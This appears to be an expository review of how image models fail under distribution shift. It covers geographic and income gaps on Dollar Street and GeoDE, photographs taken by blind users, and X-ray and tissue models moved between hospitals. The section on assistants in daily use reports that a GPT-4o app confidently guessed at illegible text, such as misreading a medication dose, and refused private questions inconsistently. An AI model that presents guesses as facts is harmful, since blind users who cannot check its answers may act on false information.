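The ResNets in the study had an average disparity of 14.5 points on Dollar Street and 5.0 on GeoDE. The best CLIP model had larger disparities, 17.0 on Dollar Street and 6.5 on GeoDE. Richards and colleagues conclude that progress on ImageNet often makes disparities worse. They report that the disparity on Dollar Street more than tripled between the weakest models and the best.

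Most of that tripling occurs between the weakest models and ordinary ResNets. A model that gets very little right anywhere can't have a large gap between regions. Suppose accuracy rises from 10% to 30% in Europe and from 5% to 15% in Africa. The gap triples, from 5 points to 15, but so does accuracy in both places. *STAMP* (2026), which proposes a way to predict how well models will do on new data, describes a similar pattern across income groups. On 1,600 Dollar Street photographs, the models its method ranked highest were more accurate for every income group, by roughly the same proportion, so richer households gained more points.

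Richards and colleagues also tested ResNets and CLIP differently on Dollar Street. They scored the ResNets by translating the dataset's labels into ImageNet classes, while CLIP chose among the original labels. The 2.5-point difference between them therefore combines the effects of changing the model and changing the test.

Across the whole set of models, accuracy on Dollar Street rose almost twice as fast for Europe as for Africa. On GeoDE, the regions improved at similar rates, and a model's score on the standard benchmarks did not predict its disparity between regions. The claim that progress widens the gap therefore holds for Dollar Street but not for GeoDE, and it holds for Dollar Street when the gap is measured in percentage points.

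Training methods that help on the standard benchmarks made little difference to the geographic gap. Richards and colleagues compared five versions of a ResNet-50 trained with such methods to an ordinary one, whose disparities were 15.2 points on Dollar Street and 5.0 on GeoDE. Only AugMix, which trains on blends of distorted copies of each picture, reduced both, to 14.2 and 3.1. The version trained to rely less on texture had a slightly larger disparity on Dollar Street, 16.2 points, although Gustafson and colleagues had found that such a network did better on oddly textured objects from the poorest homes.

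### What the labels do to the slope

For the ImageNet models, the mapping from dataset labels to ImageNet classes is strict. "Home" becomes "manufactured home", "salt" becomes "salt shaker", and "toys" becomes "toyshop". "Medication" becomes "medicine cabinet", so a network that answers "pill bottle" for a bottle of pills is marked wrong. On GeoDE, the mapping for "medicine" accepts either answer.

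This could flatten the slope by itself. If the translation leaves a share m of the photographs with no answer that is both sensible and correct, measured accuracy is (1 − m) times accuracy on the rest, and the slope shrinks by the same factor. If m is one half, a true slope of 1 would appear as 0.5.

Results from later models suggest that the effect is large. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained SigLIP models and fitted the error rate during training to a curve of the form

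$$\text{error}(x) = \alpha x^{-c} + \varepsilon,$$

where x is the amount of training and ε is the error that would remain however long training went on. For their largest model, ε was about 44% on Dollar Street and between 3.3% and 3.5% on GeoDE. The Dollar Street figure was nearly the same for training sets of one, ten and a hundred billion pictures. Extrapolations of this kind are rough, and the poorest homes may simply show things that web pictures never cover. But a floor of 44% would also be natural if many of the labels were unsuitable, and Wang and colleagues used a translation into ImageNet classes too.

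Unsuitable labels could also make Africa appear to improve more slowly. If, for illustration, no answer could be marked correct for 40% of European photographs and 70% of African ones, equal progress on the remaining photographs would raise measured accuracy twice as fast in Europe. The similar rates of improvement on GeoDE, where contributors photographed an object to fit a given name, are consistent with this explanation, but also with the simpler one that GeoDE's well-lit pictures from smartphone owners omit the homes where models make least progress.

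### Where web pictures come from

The larger models in these studies learned from pictures and captions on the web. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, estimated which countries such pictures show. They took captions containing one of 20 common words, such as "house", "kitchen" or "beach", from three widely used English collections. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's language model, to pick out any place names, look up similar names in a geographical database, and choose a country. A separate classifier then discarded pictures that didn't show what the word named. On 5,000 captions the researchers had labelled by hand, 91% of the countries the system named were right, and it found 93% of the countries in the labels.

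LAION supplied the training pictures for several CLIP models in the study by Richards and colleagues. In Re-LAION2B-en, a cleaned version of LAION's English part, 77.2% of the captions with a known location came from 15 countries, compared with 74.0% and 70.8% in two other collections. Across all three, the United States, Britain and Canada supplied 48.0% of these captions, African countries 3.8% and South American countries 1.8%. In Re-LAION2B-en, the number of pictures from a country correlated strongly with the size of its economy (rank correlation 0.84) but only weakly with its population (0.26).

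These shares describe less than half of the data, because 55.1% of the Re-LAION2B-en captions had no usable location. The proportion was much higher for household scenes, at 83.0% for kitchens and 84.8% for living rooms, compared with 19.8% for flags. The kitchen captions that do give a location may not be typical, since an estate agent has more reason to name a town than a homeowner does. The figures are therefore good evidence of a heavy tilt towards rich countries, but they give only a rough idea of which countries' kitchens a model has learned from.

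More pictures from a country also don't guarantee more variety. Basu and colleagues measured how varied each country's pictures were and found only a moderate correlation with the number of pictures, 0.54 on average. The collection has more pictures from Norway than from Mexico, but the Norwegian ones are less varied because so many show mountains and scenic views.

Scale may therefore do little to narrow the gap. A random sample ten times as large contains ten times as many images of African kitchens, but also ten times as many of American ones. The proportions stay the same, so training still rewards a network mostly for recognising common objects.

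### Keeping only English captions

Developers can control one cause of the geographic skew, the language of the captions. South America's share was 26.4% in the Spanish captions that Basu and colleagues examined and 1.8% in the English ones. Yet many developers of caption-trained models discard all captions that aren't in English.

Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this filter in *No Filter* by training the same SigLIP model on three versions of one collection. The first kept only pictures with English captions, the second kept pictures with captions in any language, and the third was the second with every caption machine-translated into English. They trained each model on ten billion examples and repeated each run three times.

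| Zero-shot accuracy | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| GeoDE | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Landmarks worldwide | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |

With English captions only, the model recognised 29.9% of Dollar Street photographs from households with up to $200 a month and 62.4% of those from the richest group, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated captions, the gap was 27.4 points.

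Translating the captions seems to matter as much as the wider choice of pictures. Without translation, average accuracy on Dollar Street rose by only 0.3 points, less than the margin of error. The test uses English labels, so a photograph with a Swahili caption helps only if the model connects the Swahili word with the English one, and translation makes that connection in advance. The gap may also have narrowed partly because the model trained on translated captions did worse than the English-only one on photographs from North America and Europe.

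The filter raises ImageNet accuracy by about two points over the translated data, which helps explain why developers use it. A developer who selects training data by ImageNet scores would choose the filtered version, which has the larger income gap.

Pouget and colleagues partly avoided the conflict by changing the order of training. A model that spent five-sixths of its training on the translated data and the last sixth on English captions alone scored 70.3% on ImageNet, level with the English-only model. It scored 45.9% on landmarks, two points above that model and about a third of the full gain. A model that began with English captions and moved to global data later lost more accuracy on ImageNet for the same improvement elsewhere.

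### A hundred times as many pictures

Wang and colleagues removed the language filter and used more pictures. They collected 100 billion captioned images and drew random samples of one billion and ten billion from them. Every model trained on 100 billion examples in total, with the smallest set repeated a hundred times, so differences between the columns below reflect the variety of pictures and not the length of training. The figures are gaps in points, between income levels for Dollar Street and between regions for GeoDE.

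| Model | Dollar Street, 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion | GeoDE, 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 32.5 | 29.9 | 29.0 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Medium | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Large | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

Wang and colleagues write that moving to 100 billion different pictures, a hundred times as many, reduces the disparity. On Dollar Street, the income gap averaged over the three model sizes fell from 31.5 points to 30.5, and almost all of the improvement came from the small model. Larger models didn't help there, and the largest had the widest gap with the full data. On GeoDE, the medium and large models had smaller gaps than the small one, whereas Richards and colleagues had found no such benefit from size on either collection.

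The researchers also report significant gains in "cultural diversity" from the extra data, but mostly on a task other than naming objects. With a hundred billion training pictures instead of ten billion, the large model was 5.4 points more accurate at guessing which country a Dollar Street photograph came from, given ten examples per country. Its accuracy at naming the object rose by 1.2 points on Dollar Street and 0.1 on GeoDE.

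In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) changed the training method instead. They added tasks such as writing captions and filling in hidden parts of a picture, and drew a tenth of the data from web pages in languages other than English. At the same model size, average accuracy on Dollar Street rose from 52.1% with the earlier SigLIP to 55.2%. When the researchers broke down the Dollar Street results by income and the GeoDE results by region, they found "very minor benefits, or no benefits" over the earlier model.

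For caption-matching models of early 2025, the gap was still about 30 points between rich and poor homes on Dollar Street, and about three or four between regions on GeoDE. The Dollar Street figure depends heavily on the scoring. In 2019, DeVries and colleagues found a gap of about 10 points between rich and poor homes when human judges accepted any reasonable match among a system's five best answers. Newer models are unlikely to be three times as unequal as those systems. Part of the difference must come from asking for a single answer, and part probably comes from marking it against labels that often don't suit what the poorest homes contain.

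### Retraining only the last layer

A remedy that needed much less computation had a far larger effect. Richards and colleagues took a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and used part of Dollar Street to retrain only the last layer, which turns the network's features into a score for each class. They then tested the network on other Dollar Street photographs and on the 20 GeoDE classes that share ImageNet labels with Dollar Street.

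| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Dollar Street | 23.5% | 76.8% |
| Disparity, Dollar Street | 17.1 points | 5.5 points |
| Accuracy, GeoDE | 65.4% | 77.0% |
| Disparity, GeoDE | 4.9 points | 1.6 points |

The features didn't change, so they must already have contained enough information to identify about three-quarters of the Dollar Street photographs, but the original last layer used it poorly. This is further evidence that the labels caused much of the network's low score, because retraining teaches it, for instance, that the correct label for a packet of tablets is "medicine cabinet". Retraining also teaches the network to ignore the hundreds of ImageNet classes that never occur in Dollar Street, which removes many possible errors.

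GeoDE is the harder test, because its photographs come from different people and none were in the training data. But some of what the network learned about labels would carry over. The label translations for both collections turn soap into "soap dispenser", so a network that has learned to give that answer for a bar of soap does better on both. Richards and colleagues don't report a control in which they retrained the layer on the same number of photographs from Europe alone, so it is hard to tell how much of the narrower gap came from the geographic variety of the photographs and how much from learning the label vocabulary.

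The distinction may not matter much to somebody who has to deploy a model in a particular place. Retraining one layer takes little computing power, and the result suggests trying it with local photographs before paying for a larger model. But this requires labelled photographs from the homes concerned, which most collections lack.

The choice of pretraining data may also help. DINOv2, which was trained on curated, unlabeled images, had the smallest GeoDE disparity of the 98 models, 2.5 points, despite being only medium-sized, but its disparity on Dollar Street remained large. Curation can also widen the gap. When Wang and colleagues used CLIP to select the five billion English image-caption pairs whose captions best matched their images, the resulting model did better on Western benchmarks and worse on the culturally diverse ones.

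Users of caption-matching models can also change the captions without changing the weights, as Nwatu and colleagues did when they added an object's purpose to its name. Captions can also name the country, as in "a photo of a kitchen in Morocco". This can only work if the model has learned to connect the country's name with pictures of its ordinary kitchens, and more than four-fifths of kitchen captions name no place. In a related test, Basu and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on LAION, for 250 pictures of each object in each country. The pictures looked fairly realistic but covered almost none of the variety in real photographs, and the cars in "India" were mostly old and dilapidated. Generating a picture is a different task from recognising one, but a recogniser that associates a country's name with a similar stereotype could do worse on homes that don't fit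 it.

### Chat models and street photographs

General chat models such as GPT-4o can answer questions about images in free text, without a list of labels. *VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared four of these models across regions, but tested them on identifying locations rather than objects. The models had to name the continent, country, city and street shown in 1,200 Google Street View images.

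In the broader of the two tests, with 60 cities in 43 countries, GPT-4o named the right city for 72.8% of images from "developed" cities and 64.3% of images from the others. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 62.5% and 61.7%. The 12.5-point drop in Huang and colleagues' abstract is for LLaVA, the weakest model, and the average drop across all four models was 7.1 points. A city counts as "developed" if it is among the 50 with the most millionaires, so the comparison is partly between famous and less famous cities. The models lean towards famous places. In the other test, Lagos supplied a tenth of the Nigerian images, but GPT-4o answered "Lagos" 43.7% of the time.

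These results are weak evidence about whether a chat model would recognise a cooking pot in Burundi as readily as one in Belgium. Street scenes contain few household objects, and the models were told to use shop signs, number plates and other text. A model can also get better at locating photographs without narrowing its geographic gaps in object recognition. SigLIP 2 identified the region of GeoDE photographs with 44.4% accuracy, against 36.2% for its predecessor, but its gaps in recognising objects hardly changed. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro have also had several generations of successors, so even the street-view gaps may be different in current models.

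## Photographs taken by blind people

Pictures can differ from a model's training data because of who took them, as well as where or when. Blind and low-vision people photograph things such as tins, letters and rows of buttons to identify them or find out what is written on them. The models that help them do this were trained mostly on pictures that sighted people took and put on the web.

A photographer who can't see the screen can't check the picture before sending it. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018) lists blur, poor lighting and a finger over the lens among the reasons a picture may not show what its owner is asking about. Some of the objects, such as white canes, braille displays and sensors that show how full a cup is, are also unusual in web pictures. Blind people often describe a thing by how it feels ("plastic cup") rather than by its colour ("yellow mug"), so the words can differ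 too.

### VizWiz and ORBIT

VizWiz began as a phone app that let blind people send a picture and a spoken question to sighted helpers. The 2018 dataset contains about 31,000 of these pictures from about 11,000 people. The users photographed things they wanted to know about, whereas most test collections contain pictures that researchers requested or found online.

*A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (Bafghi and Gurari, 2023) builds a test for models trained on ImageNet from a set of 39,189 VizWiz pictures. Sighted workers had already written five captions for each picture and marked flaws such as blur. Bafghi and Gurari searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes, then had three workers check which objects each picture showed. The resulting dataset, VizWiz-Classification, has 8,900 pictures in 200 classes. About a third of the pictures show objects from more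 than one class, and a prediction counts as correct if it matches any of them.

In *ORBIT*, Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) collected videos for a "teachable" recogniser, which learns to recognise a user's own belongings from a few examples. Seventy-seven blind and low-vision people used their phones to record 3,822 videos of 486 objects. They filmed each object alone (the "clean" videos) and among other things (the "clutter" videos). The researchers chose video because footage from a moving camera is more likely than a single photograph to include the object.

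The researchers trained four kinds of recogniser on videos from 44 collectors and tested them on videos from 17 others. Each recogniser learned a test user's objects from clean videos and then named the object in every frame of other videos. The recognisers were right in 65% to 71% of frames in clean videos and 50% to 54% in cluttered ones. Accuracy also varied widely between people, and with one recogniser it was only about 25% for the worst-served user. When the researchers trained the same recognisers on existing collections of mostly tidy images, accuracy on clean videos fell by 6 to 28 points. Training on other blind people's videos therefore helped, but it's unclear whether the gain came from the shaky camera work or the right sort of objects, because those videos supplied both.

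### Twenty-five versions of CLIP

Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, tested 25 versions of CLIP zero-shot on both collections and on two sets of web pictures, COCO and Open Images. Because the datasets have different numbers of classes, they drew many small tasks from each, all with the same number of classes and pictures per class. CLIP averaged 15.0 points lower on the blind users' pictures. Every version had a gap, which was 6.7 points for one of the largest and 22.8 for a small one trained on 14 million captioned pictures.

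The ORBIT task may be harder than the COCO task even with the same number of choices. COCO has 80 quite distinct classes, while ORBIT's collectors wrote their own labels, which include "iphone", "iphone 6" and "i phone 11 pro". A random draw from ORBIT can offer several labels that fit the same picture, so some of the 15 points may come from overlapping labels rather than from who took the photographs.

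Massiceti and colleagues trace the 15-point gap to the objects photographed, the quality of the pictures and the wording of the labels. They measured the effect of each in a separate test, and the effects don't add up to 15 points.

To test the effect of wording, they gave CLIP labels that included either the object's colour or its material. CLIP was 7.1 points more accurate with colours. They found that colours occur about four times as often as materials in the captions of three large training collections, which may explain the difference. Colour may also be more informative, since many household objects are plastic, but that can't explain why, on clean frames, adding the correct material to an object's name made the text match the picture slightly less well than the name alone.

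### Objects that captions seldom name

The researchers classed 55 of ORBIT's 486 objects as disability objects, which assist blind people and range from hearing aids to guide-dog harnesses. CLIP had to pick the right label for each object from 20 options, and the 19 wrong ones were always everyday objects of different kinds. The table gives CLIP's average accuracy and the results of two remedies.

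| Method | Videos | Disability objects | Everyday objects | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | Clean | 41.8% | 58.9% | 17.1 |
| GPT-4 descriptions | Clean | 50.1% | 57.0% | 6.9 |
| Five example pictures | Clean | 86.2% | 88.3% | 2.1 |
| Label only | Clutter | 25.8% | 50.9% | 25.1 |
| GPT-4 descriptions | Clutter | 34.2% | 49.4% | 15.2 |
| Five example pictures | Clutter | 54.5% | 69.1% | 14.6 |

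The paper's text gives the first gap as 21.1 points on clean videos, but that is the average of the clean and clutter figures. For the 42 objects that only blind people use, the gap was 22.4 points on clean videos and 28.3 in clutter. Braille note-takers, talking-book players and liquid level indicators were among the worst. Versions of CLIP trained on more data did better on everything, but the gap stayed roughly the same.

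Disability objects make up only 11% of ORBIT, so a gap of this size lowers the average there by two or three points. None of the 200 labels in VizWiz-Classification is a disability object. These objects therefore explain little of the overall 15-point gap, although a person looking for a cane is affected by the full gap for disability objects.

To see why more data didn't help, Massiceti and colleagues searched the captions of LAION-400M, LAION-2B and DataComp-1B. Disability objects matched 16 to 17 times less often than everyday ones, after allowing for the number of search terms. The true ratio is probably much larger. In the paper's own counts, about 95% of the disability matches come from a single group, glasses, whose search terms include "glass" and "frame". Without that group, the ratio is between 300 and 400. In LAION-2B, which has 2.3 billion captions, the terms for guide canes matched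 79 times and those for braille readers eight times. (These seem to be counts of different phrases and not of pictures, because "car" and "vehicle" together matched only about 85,000 times.)

The remedy with example pictures doesn't use text. It averages CLIP's features over five pictures of each object and assigns a new picture to the object with the nearest average. On clean videos this nearly closed the gap, so CLIP's features already distinguished these objects, and it mostly lacked the link between each object and its name. A person would also struggle to recognise some of the objects from their names. "Pen friend" is a product for labelling things by voice and "victor reader stream" is one for playing books, but it's hard to tell from either name what the product looks like.

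In clutter, the gap was still 14 to 15 points with 40 examples per object, so names aren't the only problem. The method also needs a well-trained model to start from. On clean videos, the remaining gap was nine or ten times as large for versions trained on fewer than 100 million pictures as for those trained on more than a billion. If some of the examples came from the same videos as the test frames, scores would be lower for a user who films a cane one day and looks for it the next.

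Training data also lacks objects that matter to blind people outdoors. *A Dataset for Crucial Object Recognition in Blind and Low-Vision Individuals' Navigation* (2024) tested seven models on videos of blind people walking, using a list of 90 objects that affect accessibility. The models failed mostly because they had not been trained to recognize the objects.

### What better photographs would change

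Massiceti and colleagues estimated the cost of each flaw with a logistic regression. If p is the probability that CLIP names the object correctly, X a list of the flaws in the picture, and D equal to 1 for an object that only blind people use and 0 otherwise, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_1 + \beta_1 X + \alpha_2 D + \beta_2 D X.$$

The term $\beta_1$ measures how much a flaw lowers accuracy with everything else equal, $\alpha_2$ measures how much the type of object lowers accuracy in a picture without flaws, and $\beta_2$ measures whether a flaw lowers accuracy more for one type of object than for the other. The table gives the average effects in points of accuracy and how common each flaw is.

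| Flaw | Share of ORBIT clean frames | Effect | Share of VizWiz-Classification | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 33% | −11 | 38% | −1 |
| Rotated view | 16% | −9 | 17% | −8 |
| Object partly hidden | 13% | −9 | 2% | −14 |
| Too dark or too bright | 4% | −23 | 9% | −8 |

Bad framing is the most common flaw in both collections, found in over half of the pictures. It had little effect on accuracy on VizWiz, and on ORBIT models did better on badly framed pictures than on well-framed ones. The ORBIT collectors began each video close to the object and then moved back, so the badly framed pictures are often close-ups, in which the object is easy to recognise.

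Multiplying each effect by the share of pictures with that flaw suggests that perfect photographs would raise scores by roughly seven points on ORBIT and three on VizWiz-Classification. They would do little to close the gap between disability objects and other objects. With the flaws held equal, CLIP scored 29 points lower on objects that only blind people use, and most flaws lowered its scores on these objects no more than on others. Closing that gap would take different training data, better names for the objects or examples from the user.

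Bafghi and Gurari's test of 100 ImageNet models also suggests that picture quality explains the smaller part of the drop in accuracy. On average, the models scored 41.9 points lower on flawed VizWiz pictures than on ImageNet, and 31.6 points lower on clean ones. But two votes out of five were enough for either label, and by their counts at least half of the "clean" pictures also carry a flaw label, so the comparison understates the harm that flaws do. The other causes are less clear. The uneven mix of classes is an unlikely explanation, because the models did about as badly on rare classes as on moderately common ones. Neither study had sighted people photograph the same objects in the same homes, which would show how much depends on the photographer and how much on the home.

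Models trained to withstand computer-generated blur and noise did no better on VizWiz than their ImageNet scores predicted. Models trained on more pictures did about four points better than predicted, but they also lost accuracy on flawed pictures.

Image quality matters much more for newer models and packaged products. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two open models on 1,859 VizWiz photographs of groceries, toiletries and similar goods. They checked the product, brand and variety in each picture by hand. The best model was right for 98% of the 729 pictures without flaws and 75% of the 1,130 with them. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell to 69% on pictures with several flaws. Blind people took both sets of pictures, and the models made very few errors on those without flaws, so unfamiliar objects can't explain much of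 the 23-point drop.

Packages have their names printed on them and white canes don't, so the result is little evidence about disability objects. The pictures have also been public for years and may have been in the models' training data. The 75% figure is not an estimate for everyday use, because Garg and colleagues chose pictures with obvious flaws and left out those that people couldn't identify. Since people could identify all the products in the test, a model that handled blur and odd angles better could remove the loss without blind people changing how they take photographs.

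### Assistants in daily use

Blind users now often talk to a chat model about a picture. For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app built on GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024. The app described each photograph in one sentence and then let the user ask questions about it. Of 551 descriptions, 92% contained nothing false.

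The answers to questions were much worse. Of the 626 questions, the researchers set aside 77 that couldn't be answered from the photograph, for example because it was too blurred. They sorted the replies to the other 549 as follows.

| Reply | Share of answerable questions |
|---|---|
| Correct | 56.6% |
| Partly correct, nothing false | 6.4% |
| Partly false | 7.8% |
| Entirely false | 14.4% |
| Refused | 10.8% |
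| Ignored the question, or technical failure | 4.0% |

GPT-4o gave false information in reply to 22.2% of the answerable questions, or 26% of those it answered. Reading text was the most common request and went wrong most often, with false information in 34.6% of cases. The mistakes were small and hard to notice, such as giving a 100 mg dose as 200 mg or getting a cooking time wrong. When text was illegible, GPT-4o tended to guess confidently. Most of its refusals concerned private or sensitive content, and they were inconsistent. It declined to tell one woman about gender or eye colour but read out a man's letter about his salary in full.

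Unusable photographs don't explain these errors, because the researchers had removed the questions that a photograph couldn't answer. But the study had no comparison group of sighted users, so it doesn't show how many of the errors come from differences between blind and sighted people's photographs and how many GPT-4o would make with anyone's. Newer models may make fewer errors.

Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people, who said that the most frequent fault in product captions was a missing detail, such as the kind of beans in a tin, and the least frequent was a completely invented caption. A partly correct answer can still be dangerous. One respondent's tool mistook tinned pears for peaches, to which her husband is very allergic. Two-thirds of those who answered said that taking a good photograph was the hardest part, and several complained that their app flags a bad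 picture without explaining how to fix it. More than half rarely or never check a caption with a sighted person.

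## Medical images from other hospitals and other patients

Like photographs taken by blind people, images from a new hospital can cause a model to do badly because of how they were made or what they show. Laboratories stain tissue in different shades, and X-ray machines process their pictures differently, even when the patients have the same disease. Hospitals also treat different people, some older or sicker than others. A model's score at a new hospital usually combines both effects, but they call for different remedies. Developers can train a model to ignore the shade of a stain, but training it to ignore every difference between hospitals would also remove real information about the patients.

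### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained models to find pneumonia in chest X-rays and tested them on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training images. They used 112,120 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The models were DenseNet-121 networks pretrained on ImageNet. No NIH or Mount Sinai patient appeared in both the training and the test images.

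The score is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

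The NIH model's score fell from 0.750 on NIH X-rays to 0.695 on Mount Sinai X-rays, and the Mount Sinai model's score fell from 0.802 on Mount Sinai X-rays to 0.717 on NIH X-rays. Comparing the models on the same images is more informative, because the two sets of images may differ in difficulty. The NIH model scored 0.107 below the Mount Sinai model on Mount Sinai X-rays, while the Mount Sinai model scored only 0.033 below the NIH model on NIH X-rays. The NIH model may have transferred worse because its training data had less than a tenth as many pneumonia cases.

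Neither model did significantly worse on the Indiana images than on images from the hospital that supplied its training data, but this is weak evidence that the models transferred well. The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the NIH model ran from 0.644 to 0.807, so the test could easily have missed a drop in performance as large as the one at Mount Sinai.

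The three hospital systems differed in their patients and labels as well as their machines. Radiologists had found signs of pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai's labels came from a program that processed the radiologists' reports and counted an X-ray as positive even if the report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Zech and colleagues describe this rule as more liberal than those the other two systems used, so some of the drop in performance may be concept shift.

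### How recognising the hospital raises a score

The model trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on the pooled test, far above its 0.733 at NIH and 0.805 at Mount Sinai. At each hospital, it did about as well as a model trained only on that hospital's data. The pooled score can be higher than both because it also includes comparisons between patients from different hospitals.

Suppose hospital A has 40 patients with pneumonia and 60 without, and hospital B has 10 with and 90 without. A program ignores the lungs and gives every patient at A a higher score than every patient at B. There are 50 × 150 = 7,500 pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without. A tied pair counts as half right.

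| Patient with pneumonia | Patient without | Pairs | Counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| A | A | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| B | B | 900 | 450 |
| B | A | 600 | 0 |

The program's AUC is 5,250 / 7,500 = 0.70, although within either hospital it can't tell a sick patient from a healthy one.

The effect was larger in the real data because pneumonia rates differed more between the hospitals. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test. Based on the overall rates, about 73% of the pairs consisted of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it, and this ranking orders all of them correctly.

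A network can easily learn to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained one that was right for 99.95% of NIH X-rays, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. One strong clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Removing the tokens wouldn't have hidden the source, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

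The same shortcut can exist inside a single hospital. Another network separated portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%), so the type of machine was somewhat predictive of the diagnosis.

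The fall from 0.931 on the pooled test to 0.815 in Indiana comes mostly from an inflated pooled score, although Zech and colleagues report it as a failure to generalise. The 0.815 was the best score any of the three models achieved in Indiana, and it was slightly above what the same model scored at either of the hospitals it was trained on. Training on two hospitals may have helped in Indiana, but with 39 cases the improvement could be due to chance.

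### Changing how common pneumonia is

A network that can recognise a hospital doesn't necessarily use this ability to predict disease. To test whether one does, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from NIH and half from Mount Sinai. Overall, 5% of the patients in each set had pneumonia, but the split of cases between the hospitals varied. The last column of the table is calculated from the two hospitals' pneumonia rates and gives the AUC for ranking patients by hospital alone.

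| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC, pooled test | AUC, Indiana | AUC from hospital alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 | 0.76 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 | 0.76 |

When pneumonia rates were equal across hospitals, knowing the hospital did not help predict the diagnosis, and the model scored nearly the same in Indiana as on the pooled test. The pooled score rose as the rates moved further apart. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia, because the sets were designed to differ only in where the pneumonia cases came from.

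The evidence that the shortcut also damaged performance elsewhere is weaker. All four models trained on unequal rates did worse in Indiana than the balanced model, but their confidence intervals overlap with that of the balanced model. The significance tests compared each model's pooled score with its Indiana score, and a higher pooled score would widen that difference even if the Indiana score stayed the same.

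Where a disease is rarer, a larger share of the X-rays a model flags for doctors are also false alarms. Zech and colleagues set the model trained on both hospitals to catch 95% of pneumonia cases at each site. At Mount Sinai, 49% of the X-rays it flagged showed pneumonia, compared with 1.5% at NIH. The model was somewhat worse at clearing patients without pneumonia at NIH, but even if it had done as well there as at Mount Sinai, only about 2% of the X-rays it flagged at NIH would have shown pneumonia. Most of the difference comes from label shift, which a developer can't remove by making the images look more alike.

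### Tumour patches from five hospitals

Camelyon17-WILDS, the tissue-slide dataset in WILDS, removes the advantage of recognising the hospital. Koh and colleagues cut about 450,000 patches, each 96 by 96 pixels, from 50 lymph-node slides, ten from each of five hospitals in the Netherlands. The label records whether the central 32 by 32 pixels of a patch contain any breast-cancer tumour. Half of the patches from every hospital contain tumour, so a model that predicted the label from the hospital alone would be right half the time.

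A DenseNet-121 was trained from scratch on images from three hospitals. Images from the fourth were used to decide when to stop training, and images from the fifth were used for the final test. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs, with the standard deviation in brackets. The runs differed only in their random seed, which sets things like the network's starting weights.

| Tested on | Standard training | Group DRO | IRM | CORAL |
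|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out patches, training hospitals | 93.2% (5.2) | 93.7% (5.2) | 91.6% (7.7) | 95.4% (3.6) |
| Fourth hospital | 84.9% (3.1) | 85.5% (2.2) | 86.2% (1.4) | 86.2% (1.4) |
| Fifth hospital | 70.3% (6.4) | 68.4% (7.3) | 64.2% (8.1) | 59.5% (7.7) |

With standard training, accuracy fell by 22.9 points at the fifth hospital. Koh and colleagues chose that hospital for the test because its slides looked the most distinctive, so a typical new hospital would probably cause a smaller loss. The score at the fourth hospital is somewhat inflated because they stopped training when it was highest. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes a rerun that didn't use either new hospital to select the model. That model scored 96.6% on held-out patches from the training hospitals and 78.7% and 67.3% at the two new ones.

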